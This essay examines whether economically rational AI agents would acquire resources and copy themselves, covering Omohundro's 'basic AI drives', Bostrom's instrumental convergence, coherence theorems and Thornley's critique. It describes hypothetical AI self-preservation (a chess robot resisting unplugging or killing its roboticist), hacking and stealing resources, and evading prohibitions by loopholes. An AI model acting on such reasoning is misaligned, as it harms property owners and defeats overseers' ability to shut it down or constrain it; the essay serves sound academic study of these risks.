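# Whether economically rational AI agents would acquire resources and copy themselves

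## What is the claim, and what is an economically rational agent?

In 2007 and 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently capable AI system with a goal would come to behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks. He argued that such a system, whatever its goal, would try to stay switched on, gather resources and copy itself unless its designers had built in something to stop it. Philosophers and AI researchers now usually call this idea *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different ultimate goals would share certain intermediate ones.

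Omohundro's recurring example is a robot that plays chess. Its only goal is to win as many games as it can against good players, which includes nothing about money, other computers or people. Omohundro predicted in a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that a powerful enough robot of this kind would still resist attempts to switch it off, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. Each of these would help it win more games. An unplugged robot wins none, a second computer lets it search more positions, money buys chess books and tutors, and a copy can play games of its own. Omohundro added in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that if the robot believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

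Ordinary chess programs do none of this. They choose only among legal moves and do not model the power cable. The prediction is about a system that can act in the world outside the board and foresee how its actions will affect that world, including itself.

### The model from economics

An *agent*, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions to bring about some goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) applies the argument to companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria as well as machines. A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it wants only because it helps with a final goal. For the chess robot, winning is final and staying plugged in is instrumental, so the argument doesn't depend on the robot fearing death. In a chapter of a 2012 Springer volume, Omohundro considered a robot that values good chess no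 matter who plays it. If that robot became convinced that another system was just as committed to chess and could make better use of the robot's parts, it would sacrifice itself.

Economists represent what an agent wants with a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The function may be selfish or not. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, put an agent that seeks wealth beside an altruistic one that spends its resources on world peace, and the same theory describes both. What the agent believes is a separate matter, which the theory represents with probabilities. The two come together in *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

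$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ is a possible outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to $o$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. An *economically rational agent* always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the robot's utility be the number of games it wins over the next year, and give it two options:

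- It can carry on with its own computer, which brings 1,000 wins for certain.
- It can break into a second computer. With probability 0.6 this succeeds and the robot wins 2,000 games. With probability 0.4 the owner notices and has it unplugged after 100 wins.

The expected utility of the break-in is 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 100 = 1,240, so the robot breaks in. It values the second computer only for the extra wins it would bring, and its calculation leaves out the owner's loss. If the chance of success were below about 47%, the same robot with the same goal would leave the computer alone.

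A real agent would have to choose among long sequences of actions, with new observations after each, which makes the calculation enormous. In the 2012 chapter, Omohundro estimated that the straightforward method takes on the order of $N S^N A^N$ computational steps, for $N$ moments of choice with $S$ possible observations and $A$ possible actions. With ten of each, that is $10^{21}$ steps. No physical machine is fully rational in this sense outside very simple settings. Omohundro didn't claim otherwise, but he argued that the drives apply with nearly the same force to systems that only approximate the ideal. He gave the example of an insect, which is good at dodging predators even though its responses are fixed.

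### Why Omohundro calls the drives "economic"

Every computation and physical action uses up or occupies resources. Omohundro counts four basic physical ones: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. Money, computing power and information matter to an agent because they help it get or save these four, or make better choices. In the Summit talk, Omohundro described a rational system as a device for converting resources into expected utility.

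If that is what an agent is, there are only so many ways for it to do better. The 2012 chapter sorts them into four groups:

- self-protection, which keeps the agent from losing the resources it has (its own hardware and program among them)
- acquisition, which brings in new resources
- efficiency, which gets more utility out of the same resources
- creativity, which finds new ways of turning resources into utility

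Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, placed copying under self-preservation. In his one-sentence versions of 2016, he listed it separately and gave a different reason, that copies can play more chess. A goal can support one of these arguments without supporting the other.

Omohundro calls all these tendencies *drives*, meaning instrumental goals that arise from very many final goals and that an agent acts on unless something counteracts them. The drives are economic because an agent is free to ignore them but loses something by doing so. Omohundro said in 2007 that a system whose top-level goals contradict a drive need not follow it, "but there is an economic cost to not doing them." In the example above, a robot that declines the break-in gives up 240 expected wins.

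Anything in the utility function that outweighs those 240 wins will change the robot's choice. Suppose the designers subtract 500 for every break-in, successful or not. The expected utility of breaking in falls to 740, so the robot stays with its own computer. Omohundro (2008) allowed for this in *The Basic AI Drives*, where he defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." He saw these drives as defaults that designers could change.

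He doubted, though, that they could do so one prohibition at a time. In the 2012 chapter, the designers of the chess robot try to keep it from robbing people at cash machines by giving it very low utility whenever it comes within ten feet of one. The robot still has a use for the money, so it robs people from ten feet away. If they forbid it to steal, it looks for ways of getting money that don't count as stealing, or hires someone. Omohundro's remedy was to give such systems cooperative goals from the start and to surround them with laws and enforcement, as people do with each other. In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that aligning the goals of machines with human values is extremely hard.

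The qualifier also makes the claim harder to test. An AI system that leaves other people's computers alone is not a counterexample if its developers trained it to do so, and one that breaks into a computer is only weak support if someone's instructions encouraged it. Testing a default requires cases where neither training nor instructions encouraged or discouraged the behavior, and these are hard to find among systems that companies have trained at length to behave well.

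In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) objected that the word "drive" suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most adults in modern societies file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. The chess robot is meant to seek electricity for the same kind of reason.

### How the claim developed

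Omohundro presented the argument at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 9 September 2007. He used the rational agent of microeconomics, *Homo economicus*, as his model. He conceded that it describes humans badly but argued that it would describe AI systems much better. His paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, posted that October, concerned systems that understand and rewrite their own programs. *The Basic AI Drives*, published in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008, made the broader claim that the drives would appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design." The argument extends to this broader class on the single premise that any system with a goal has a reason to improve itself, because an improvement would benefit it for its whole future.

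The later papers rely less on that premise. The 2012 chapter deals at length with systems that have limited computing power and are shaped by something more rational than themselves, as evolution shapes organisms and engineers shape machines. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, added that military and economic pressure favours autonomous systems, and that their designers will want them to be approximately rational because rational systems do the job better. On this version, a machine could develop the drives without ever editing its own code. The *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2014, and it became the journal's most downloaded paper, according to Omohundro (2014) in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*.

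By then the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had given the idea the form most people now know. His 2012 paper sets out two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so we can't assume that a highly intelligent chess robot would give up chess for other goals. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain instrumental goals would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

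Bostrom credited the underlying idea to Omohundro but made a weaker claim. Omohundro wrote about what almost all systems will do, while Bostrom wrote about what is likely for many agents. Bostrom's thesis requires intelligence, by which he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, but it does not require a system to become an expected-utility maximiser. He expected more intelligent agents to be better at noticing what would serve their goals. The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of mind and goal are possible, not which ones developers will produce.

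### The steps of the argument

The argument from "this system has a goal" to "this system will take resources and copy itself without regard for anyone else" depends on five claims, and a critic can accept some while rejecting others.

1. *The system becomes rational.* A sufficiently capable AI system ends up as an economically rational agent, or close to one. Omohundro's main reason is that a system with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing, and that a system able to change itself would repair the fault.
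2. *Resources help.* For almost any final goal, more resources mean more expected utility. The 2012 chapter argues that extra resources can never hurt, since an agent may leave them unused. That is less than the claim needs, because getting them takes effort and risk, and the gain has to be worth it.
3. *Copies help.* A further running copy of the system serves its goal, either as insurance or as an extra pair of hands. Whether it does depends on what exactly the goal counts. A robot that values only the games it plays itself, on its original hardware, gains little from a twin.
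4. *Others' interests do not count.* The utility function gives no weight to the people whose resources the system could take. They can still affect its choice if they are able to make taking costly, as the owner of the second computer did by threatening to pull the plug.
5. *Real systems resemble the model.* The AI systems that people build are enough like economically rational agents for the predictions to carry over.

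An agent could fit the claims about rationality, resources and copies and still rent its computers rather than steal them, if it cared about the owners or if theft were too risky. Bostrom's version of the argument does not require full economic rationality. If real systems match the model poorly, the earlier claims may still describe ideal agents but predict little about the machines in use. Mathematicians can work on parts of the argument without settling that question, and in 2016 Omohundro welcomed an early formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares as a great start.

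The word "almost" also matters, because Omohundro always admitted exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. He called such goals perverse. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where people debate these arguments, adds the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Omohundro considered the exceptions irrelevant to most real systems. That is plausible for a machine whose goal is to destroy itself, but less obvious for modest goals, such as winning one game and then stopping, which people often give machines.

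## Would a self-improving system become economically rational?

Omohundro expected self-improvement to turn any AI system into an economically rational agent, whether it started out using neural networks, theorem provers or simulated evolution, as systems of the time did. No system in 2007 could rewrite every part of itself, though he knew of at least five groups trying to build one that could.

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, thought a developer would fail if they tried to forbid a capable system from changing itself. The system could build a second system with the improved design, hire someone to act for it, or leave its own program untouched and run better code through an interpreter.

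Omohundro used what AI researchers now call a *coherence argument* to explain why a self-improving system's changes to itself would make it rational. If an agent's choices do not maximise expected utility, there are situations in which it is certain to lose resources and gain nothing, so it has a reason to become an expected-utility maximiser. The mathematics behind the argument dates from 1944.

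### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses among *lotteries*, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. They put four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences:

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
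- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come mixed with the same chance of something else: $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for any lottery $Z$ and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. A small enough risk of Z is worth taking for the sake of X.

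The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility.

The chess robot shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose its best possible outcome is 2,000 wins, with a utility of 1, and its worst is no wins, with a utility of 0. The axioms ensure that the robot is indifferent between 1,000 certain wins and a gamble that gives some particular chance of 2,000 wins and otherwise none. If that chance is 0.6, then the utility of 1,000 wins is 0.6. (It would be 0.5 if the robot valued every win equally.) Independence lets us replace the 1,000 wins with that gamble wherever they occur, so a coin toss between 1,000 wins and none is worth as much to the robot as a 0.3 chance of 2,000 wins. The robot must therefore prefer a 0.35 chance of 2,000 wins to the coin toss. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a single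 chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases like a horse race, where nobody knows the probabilities and the agent has only its own degrees of belief. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave another version in 1963.

The theorem is not about losing money, and it gives no reason to think that a machine would satisfy its axioms. Omohundro admitted that it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history must obey them. He tried instead to show that a system that violates the axioms has what he called *vulnerabilities*, meaning anything that uses up its resources with no benefit from its own point of view.

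### Money pumps and Dutch books

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It drives in circles, wasting time and energy, and never ends up anywhere better by its own standards.

Suppose the agent starts in Chicago with 100 dollars and will pay a dollar for each move to a city it prefers. It pays one dollar to move to New York, a second to move to Memphis and a third to return to Chicago, which leaves it with 97 dollars. After 33 rounds, it has one dollar left.

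Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds the condition that the agent knows in advance what decisions it will face, because otherwise the loss might come from ignorance rather than from the preferences.

An agent can waste resources by acting irrationally even when no one else profits. When Omohundro was younger, a male bird saw its reflection in his car's bumper, mistook it for a rival and flew at it for hours. The bird came back every day for a month but gained no territory or offspring from these attacks.

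A *Dutch book* is a similar trap that exploits an agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent gives a horse a 60% chance of winning and also a 60% chance of not winning. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the horse wins, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $1.20 and gets $1 back however the race ends. An agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability never accepts such a pair of bets.

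### Why self-repair might go further than evolution

Had the bird's ancestors evolved among shiny car bumpers, Omohundro argued, males that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring and the fault would have disappeared. Natural selection removes a fault only where it does harm. Markets work similarly, since traders look for people who make bad bets and take their money, which teaches the victims to bet better. Neither process removes a fault that no rival is exploiting yet. Omohundro used this to explain why humans are very rational in situations that were common during their evolution and less rational in others.

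A self-improving system could examine its own preferences, find the loop from Memphis to Chicago and remove it before anyone could exploit it by selling the system tickets. Each remaining fault would give the system a reason to change itself again, and a fully rational agent would have no such faults. Economic rationality is therefore supposed to be an *attractor*, a state that systems of many designs would move towards and then stay in.

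In 2008, Omohundro attached an important condition to his claim that a system would remove its irrationalities, which was that doing so must not take too many resources. In the Stanford talk he also described a *resource balance principle*, on which a rational agent divides each resource among its parts so that the last unit brings the same gain everywhere. He applied this to thinking too, and said that at some point acting has higher expected utility than thinking further. By the same reasoning, a system should stop repairing its preferences once another hour of repairs would gain it less than an hour spent on something else. It would then remain less than fully rational, to a degree that depends on how much it loses from the remaining faults.

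### Any behaviour maximises something

The traveller seemed irrational because it paid three dollars to end up in Chicago, where it already was. But suppose it wanted the round trip itself, in that order and at that price. We can write a utility function over whole histories of the world that assigns 1 to every history containing the trip and 0 to all others, and the traveller maximized that function. We can construct a function like this for any behaviour, including the bird's.

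If every sequence of decisions maximises some utility function, calling an agent an expected-utility maximiser is uninformative. The AI researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo have both made this objection, and Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh raised it directly against Omohundro in *AI prediction case study 5*.

The coherence argument has a problem whether utility functions are defined broadly or narrowly. If a utility function can be about whole histories, every agent is already economically rational, and self-improvement can't make it more so. If it can only be about a few things, such as which city the agent is in and how much money it has, then maximising expected utility does rule out some behaviour, but we need a separate reason to think that those are the things the system cares about. A vulnerability is a loss by the agent's own standards, so we can't recognise one until we know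 what the agent wants.

Omohundro reasonably answers that engineers build machines to win games or earn money, and that the loop is plainly a waste for such goals. Armstrong and his co-authors similarly argue that general predictions about utility maximisers hold only for agents with fairly simple goals, but that most of the goals people propose for AI systems are simple. This seems right to me, but it is a claim about what developers want from their machines and can't be derived from a theorem.

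### Preferences with gaps

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes a claim often made by AI safety researchers, that certain theorems show an agent is open to sure losses unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley found that none of the theorems they cited has that conclusion. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's version of it are not about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The closest is the complete class theorem. It concerns policies for which no alternative does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all others, and shows that these are the policies that maximise expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

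Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent forced to choose can pick an option without doing either. Someone choosing between two pots of ten one-dollar bills is indifferent, so adding a bill to one pot makes them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this second case a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent it, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the extra dollar would make the egg preferable.

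A money pump seems at first to work here too. Let A be the egg, A⁻ the egg less one dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻, but it has a gap between A and B and another between B and A⁻. It starts with A, and someone offers it B in exchange. It may accept, since it doesn't prefer A to B. If it is then offered A⁻ for B, it may accept again. It now has the same egg and a dollar less.

But the agent's preferences never required it to accept both offers, whereas the traveller preferred each move it paid for. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it earlier turned down. After giving up A for B, it would then refuse A⁻ and keep the album. It doesn't prefer A⁻ to B, so it loses nothing by its own standards when it refuses.

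Thornley also argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule makes it act against its preferences only if it forbids B, because B is worse than A, and leaves the agent with C, which is worse than B. In that case B and C are both worse than A, so the agent would have foreseen this and kept A.

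An agent that follows a simpler rule, trading only for things it strictly prefers, will also keep its dollar in this example, but it can miss free gains. Suppose that anyone who accepts the album will next be offered the egg plus a dollar. This agent refuses the album, so it never gets the second offer. Acting well with incomplete preferences therefore takes some memory and foresight, though no more than Omohundro expected of a self-improving system.

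Thornley traces the mistake to the 2007 paper in which Omohundro argued that an agent without vulnerabilities must be rational. The Memphis example shows how circular preferences harm an agent. The agent with the egg doesn't have circular preferences, since its only strict preference among the three options is for A over A⁻. It passes Omohundro's test but isn't an expected-utility maximiser.

Gustafsson argues for all four axioms, but Thornley notes that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. The argument for continuity has a further weakness, since an agent that violates this axiom may behave oddly without incurring a sure loss. For example, it may pay a penny to remove a 1% risk of some disaster and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-billion risk.

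Shah objected to the title of Thornley's essay. In the discussion under it, he gave a small coherence theorem about an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If no circular series of moves would make the agent pay overall, its preferences among three worlds cannot form a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences. Shah had already pointed out that the theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent has a price for every move. They agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or just left an assumption unstated. Shah thinks coherence theorems alone can't support an argument for AI risk. One also has to argue that the AI will be goal-directed, and he thinks there are plausible arguments for that.

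One could also reply that the choices of Thornley's agent look like those of an expected-utility maximiser. It traded the egg for the album and then refused to trade the album for the egg less a dollar, as an agent would if it valued the album at least as highly as the egg. Perhaps its early choices fill the gaps in its preferences, and it behaves consistently from then on.

That may be true of a single series of offers. But if Thornley's agent had started with the album, it might have swapped it for the egg less a dollar, as if it valued that at least as highly. Its choices fit different utility functions depending on the order of the offers, so to predict them we would have to know what it has turned down. By contrast, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an expected-utility maximiser as choosing from a fixed ranking, without regard to its past choices.

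### How much does exploitability cost?

A trader can profit from a system with circular preferences only if the trader knows about the circle and has the right goods to sell, and the system keeps buying. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out that people break the axioms yet seldom lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick, although they do fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks. An AI system that could keep its losses similarly small would be under little pressure to become fully rational.

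Most exploitation in ordinary life works through force, lies or better information, rather than through the victim's inconsistent preferences. An investor with consistent preferences can still lose money to one who knows more about the company. A system with limited time for self-improvement might therefore gain more from studying the stock market than from making its preferences consistent.

Some organisations appear to succeed despite having circular preferences. Omohundro remarked that irrationality in a whole often comes from conflict between rational parts. Suppose a board of three directors is choosing a city for its headquarters. The first ranks Memphis above New York above Chicago, the second New York above Chicago above Memphis, and the third Chicago above Memphis above New York. Each director is consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers Memphis to New York, New York to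 Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, which is the loop in Omohundro's example. Companies under heavy competition still let their boards vote by majority. Presumably such loops seldom arise, or a simple habit like not reopening settled votes keeps them from doing much harm.

A system may also have to give up something it values to become rational. The traveller, for example, has to drop one of its three preferences to break its loop. If it comes to prefer Memphis to Chicago, its future self will pay a dollar to move from Chicago to Memphis, which its present self regards as paying to be worse off. Omohundro argued at Stanford that a rational agent protects its utility function because a changed one would lead it to do things it now rates poorly. An agent that isn't yet rational has a similar reason to be wary of changes that would make it rational.

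Armstrong and his co-authors raise a more general worry, that an expected-utility maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. A system that understood itself poorly might decide that becoming such a maximiser was too dangerous, because it could permanently lose some of its values. They add that a group of agents might agree to give up individual rationality to keep the group together.

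One commenter on the case study answered part of this criticism by arguing that people who trade some rationality for pleasure are not a counterexample, since rationality was only meant to be an instrumental goal. That is correct, but it also means that a system would make itself more rational only until further improvement was no longer worth the resources it required.

### A pressure towards consistency

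Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known defenders of coherence arguments, begins Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by asking why an AI would care which formalism is popular with academics. He answers that many different theorems lead to expected utility, and that no competing theory of choice has comparable support. But if Thornley is right that these theorems assume complete preferences, having several of them doesn't add to the evidence that an AI system would have such preferences.

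Katja Grace has defended a more modest claim, that coherence arguments show a pressure towards maximising expected utility but do not prove that a system will end up doing so. Most of the objections do not defeat this claim. A system that aims to make money has a reason to change if it detects that it has paid three dollars to end up with what it already had, and a more capable system will detect more of these cases. Developers add to the pressure when they discard systems that waste resources. But the pressure is strongest on faults that are common and cause large losses, and it may be close to zero for a preferential gap that never causes a loss.

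Armstrong and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion about Omohundro's argument as a whole. They considered it nearly certain that an AI system of a generic design *could* develop the drives, but thought further assumptions were needed to show that it very likely *would*.

Researchers can study the drives without settling whether a self-improving system would become economically rational. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and is sceptical of attempts to derive it from the argument that agents who violate it are open to sure losses. The assumption concerns how an agent pursues its goals and leaves the goals themselves open, so he can still ask what agents with very different goals would have in common.

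Some of the drives may not need full economic rationality. The agent with the egg and the album prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, and presumably the album plus a dollar to the album alone, so it would pick up a free dollar. Gaps in an agent's preferences matter more when it must give something up or take a risk to get resources. The chess robot broke into a second computer because it preferred that gamble to the certain wins from its own machine. A robot with incomplete preferences might have no preference between the two, even if the break-in became slightly more likely to succeed. We then couldn't predict from its goal whether it would break in.

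Some researchers want to build such gaps into AI agents on purpose. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a post on a personal blog, mentions proposals to use agents with incomplete preferences to address the *shutdown problem*, which is the problem of designing an AI that lets people switch it off. If the chess robot had a gap between losing power today and losing power next year, it would have no reason to give up chess wins to guard its plug. Omohundro's argument suggests that a self-improving robot would eventually close the gap. If Thornley is right, the robot could keep the gap without ever suffering a sure loss because of it.

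## How many resources would a rational agent want, and what would make it stop?

An agent that prefers more dollars to fewer will take a free one, even if its preferences don't rank every pair of options. But few resources are free, so how many an agent acquires depends on how much each one adds to its goal and what the agent must give up to get it.

Omohundro started from the premise that extra resources never hurt, since an agent can leave them unused. In the Stanford talk, he illustrated this with the size of a program. A larger program can store answers instead of recomputing them, and at the extreme it becomes a huge table that lists every answer. Extra space never makes the best available program slower, but each addition usually helps less than the one before. He expected computing power in general to follow a similar pattern. The first increments would let a system grasp the broad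 structure of its surroundings, later ones would add only nuances, and once the system has enough computing power to be fully rational, its expected utility would stop rising.

An agent's utility may level off as its resources grow, even if it never falls. The argument also assumes that keeping a surplus has no downside, but an idle computer may need guarding or make its owner look suspicious.

Omohundro gave two reasons for an agent to hurry. It can use a resource for longer if it gets it earlier, and whoever reaches a resource first can keep others away from it. A computer that adds ten wins a day adds 3,650 wins over a year if the robot gets it on the first day, and half as many if it gets it six months later. Since most resources are in space, he expected such systems to explore it and try to reach every region first. These are reasons for an agent to get useful resources sooner, but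 they don't show how many it has a use for. Hurrying can also cost more if computers will be cheaper next month.

### Where the agent stops

Economists have a standard rule for this. A rational agent keeps acquiring a resource until the next unit would add less than it costs.

Suppose an agent has a goal that either succeeds or fails, and success is worth 1. With one unit of resources its chance of success is 50%, and each further unit halves the remaining chance of failure. If a unit costs $c$, the agent picks the number of units $n$ that maximises

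$$1 - \frac{1}{2^n} - cn$$

At a cost of 0.1 a unit, the figures are:

| Units | Chance of success | Gain from the last unit | Expected utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.125 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 0.0625 | 0.5375 |

The agent stops at three units. A fourth would still make success more likely, but it would add only 0.0625 and cost 0.1. If units were free, the agent would never stop, because every unit makes success more likely.

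Between these cases, the amount the agent wants grows slowly as resources get cheaper. If the price falls a thousandfold, to 0.0001, the agent stops at thirteen units, and after another thousandfold fall it stops at twenty-three. It would go on forever at a positive price only if the price kept falling by about half with every unit.

By contrast, suppose an agent values every paperclip equally. If each unit of metal and machinery yields 100 paperclips, and getting it uses up materials that would have made 40, the thousandth unit is worth as much to the agent as the first. The agent therefore takes every unit it can find on those terms, and stops only when getting the next one would use up materials for more than 100 paperclips.

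Omohundro used the same rule to explain why small-brained insects persist alongside mammals. In a simple enough niche, a larger brain uses more resources than it brings in. He didn't draw the parallel conclusion that a machine with a simple enough task would want only modest resources.

Acquiring a unit of a resource costs an economically rational agent something only if the agent could have used the same time, energy or money better elsewhere, if getting the unit puts its goal at risk, or if its designers have written a cost into the goal. The agent doesn't get tired, and the owner's loss matters to it only if its utility function includes that loss. An owner who fights back can make acquisition costly. So can the need for a powerful helper that the agent might not be able to control, which is the central cost in a model by the economist Joshua Gans. Agents in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's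 formal model likewise take resources that yield more than they cost to take.

### How the shape of the goal matters

When the chess robot broke into a second computer, it traded 1,000 certain wins for a 60% chance of 2,000 and a 40% chance of 100. It took this gamble because it valued every win equally, which means its utility is *linear* in wins.

Suppose the robot's utility is the logarithm of its number of wins, so that each further win is worth less to it than the last. Going from 1,000 wins to 2,000 is then worth as much as going from 100 to 200. The break-in has an expected utility of about 6.40, against 6.91 for not attempting it, so the robot doesn't break in. It values the gamble at about 600 certain wins. Economists call an agent like this *risk-averse*. It won't risk much to get a second computer, but it would still accept one as a gift, because more wins always increase its utility.

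A *bounded* goal has an upper limit on utility, like the 1 for success in the table. A *satiable* goal can be fully met, after which further resources add nothing. If the robot's goal is to win 1,000 games, its own computer is already enough to meet it, and the break-in would only lower its chances to 60%.

However, a satiable goal with a modest-sounding target can make an agent more reckless than an unlimited goal would, if the target is beyond the agent's present means. If the target is 1,500 wins, the robot is certain to fail using only its own computer, so it will break in however small the chance of success. The robot with the linear goal would break in only if that chance was at least 47%.

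Deadlines also limit what is worth acquiring. A robot that cares only about games won by Friday has no use for a computer that arrives on Saturday, or for a chess course that takes a month. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, mentions short time horizons, risk aversion and goals that take few resources to fulfil as possible ways to keep an AI from building vast infrastructure. Each makes long-term investment less attractive than working directly on the problem.

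An agent that discounts the future, giving less weight to a benefit the later it comes, would not necessarily stop expanding. Bostrom considered an agent that discounts at a constant rate and can't travel faster than light. The speed limit restricts how fast its holdings can grow, while the weight it gives to later gains shrinks exponentially. But he pointed out that the agent discounts the resources needed to launch a spacecraft in the distant future by the same factor as the resources the spacecraft will bring back, so if launching is worthwhile now, it will be worthwhile then.

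The delay between an investment and its return doesn't cancel out in this way. Take an agent that gives each year 10% less weight than the year before. If a spacecraft uses one unit of resources and brings back two after ten years, those two are worth about 0.7 units at launch, so the agent won't send it at any date. If the spacecraft brings back three, they are worth about 1.05 units, and the agent sends it whenever it has the chance. Heavy discounting therefore restricts an agent to investments that return resources quickly, but it doesn't set a date after which the agent has enough.

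### Could an agent ever be sure it had finished?

Bostrom argued that even an agent with a satiable goal might acquire resources without limit. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it has made 32 and that they all meet the specification. It could then run more batches of tests. Each batch would be less useful than the last, but the agent would keep testing "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility."

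In the 2014 book's version, the agent's goal is to make a million paperclips. A sensible agent learns about its paperclips only through uncertain evidence, so it never assigns zero probability to having miscounted. It might keep making paperclips to be safe, or build an enormous computer to look for some obscure way it could have failed. John Danaher, who writes on law and the ethics of technology, quotes this example in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

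This is the zero-cost case in the table. The agent already has nearly everything it wants, so it has no better use for its time and will keep acquiring resources for even a tiny gain.

Bostrom similarly argued that an agent that cares only about its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the cosmos, to build computers that work out how best to run the planet and defences to protect it. He thought acquiring these resources would take less and less effort, since a single self-reproducing spacecraft could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe. But he noted that agents may often find acquisition not worth the effort if they lack such technology, have equally powerful rivals, or arrive after others have taken everything.

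It seems right that an agent can never be completely certain, but this is a better reason for endless checking than for endless acquisition. Suppose the agent has counted its paperclips several times and puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million. Anything more it does can gain it at most a millionth of the value of success. If seizing a factory to build better instruments carries even a one-in-a-thousand chance that people destroy the paperclips in response, the expected loss is about a thousand times the largest possible gain. Recounting with the camera it already has carries no such risk, so a cautious agent would do that instead.

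The same calculation works if we replace the table's cost of 0.1 with a 1% risk that each acquisition ruins everything. The agent then acquires a sixth unit and stops, because a seventh would remove less than one percentage point of doubt.

More resources may also do little to reduce the agent's remaining doubts. A second camera helps if the first one might be broken, but it doesn't help much if the agent worries that all its evidence is misleading or that it has misunderstood what counts as a paperclip.

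Bostrom was mostly concerned with a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition, and for such an agent the risk could be far smaller than one in a thousand. It might consider people the main threat to its paperclips, and then leaving people alone would be the risky choice. Such a threat matters only if the paperclips must keep existing, since nobody can undo the fact that the agent once made 32. The certainty argument gives little reason to expect a weaker agent, or one whose goal concerns only what it has done, to grab resources.

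Danaher doubted whether anyone could settle such questions. He did not know what to make of Bostrom's replies, which rely on remote possibilities that may or may not become likely once a very advanced AI exists.

### Prohibitions and budgets

Developers choose the goals they try to give their systems, so they could aim for goals that limit acquisition. The obvious way is to forbid the harmful means. The designers of Omohundro's chess robot did this by giving it a kind of revulsion to cash machines, which makes it lose utility when it is near one. If the money would bring the robot 50 wins but it would lose utility worth 60 wins by going near the machine, it keeps away.

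But the money is still worth 50 wins, because a prohibition makes one source of resources less attractive without reducing the agent's demand for them. So the robot looks for the next best way to get the money that complies with the letter of the rule, which is why it ended up robbing people from just outside the forbidden distance. Omohundro (2008) had already warned that a system can get around an internal revulsion in many ways unless the designers formulate it very carefully.

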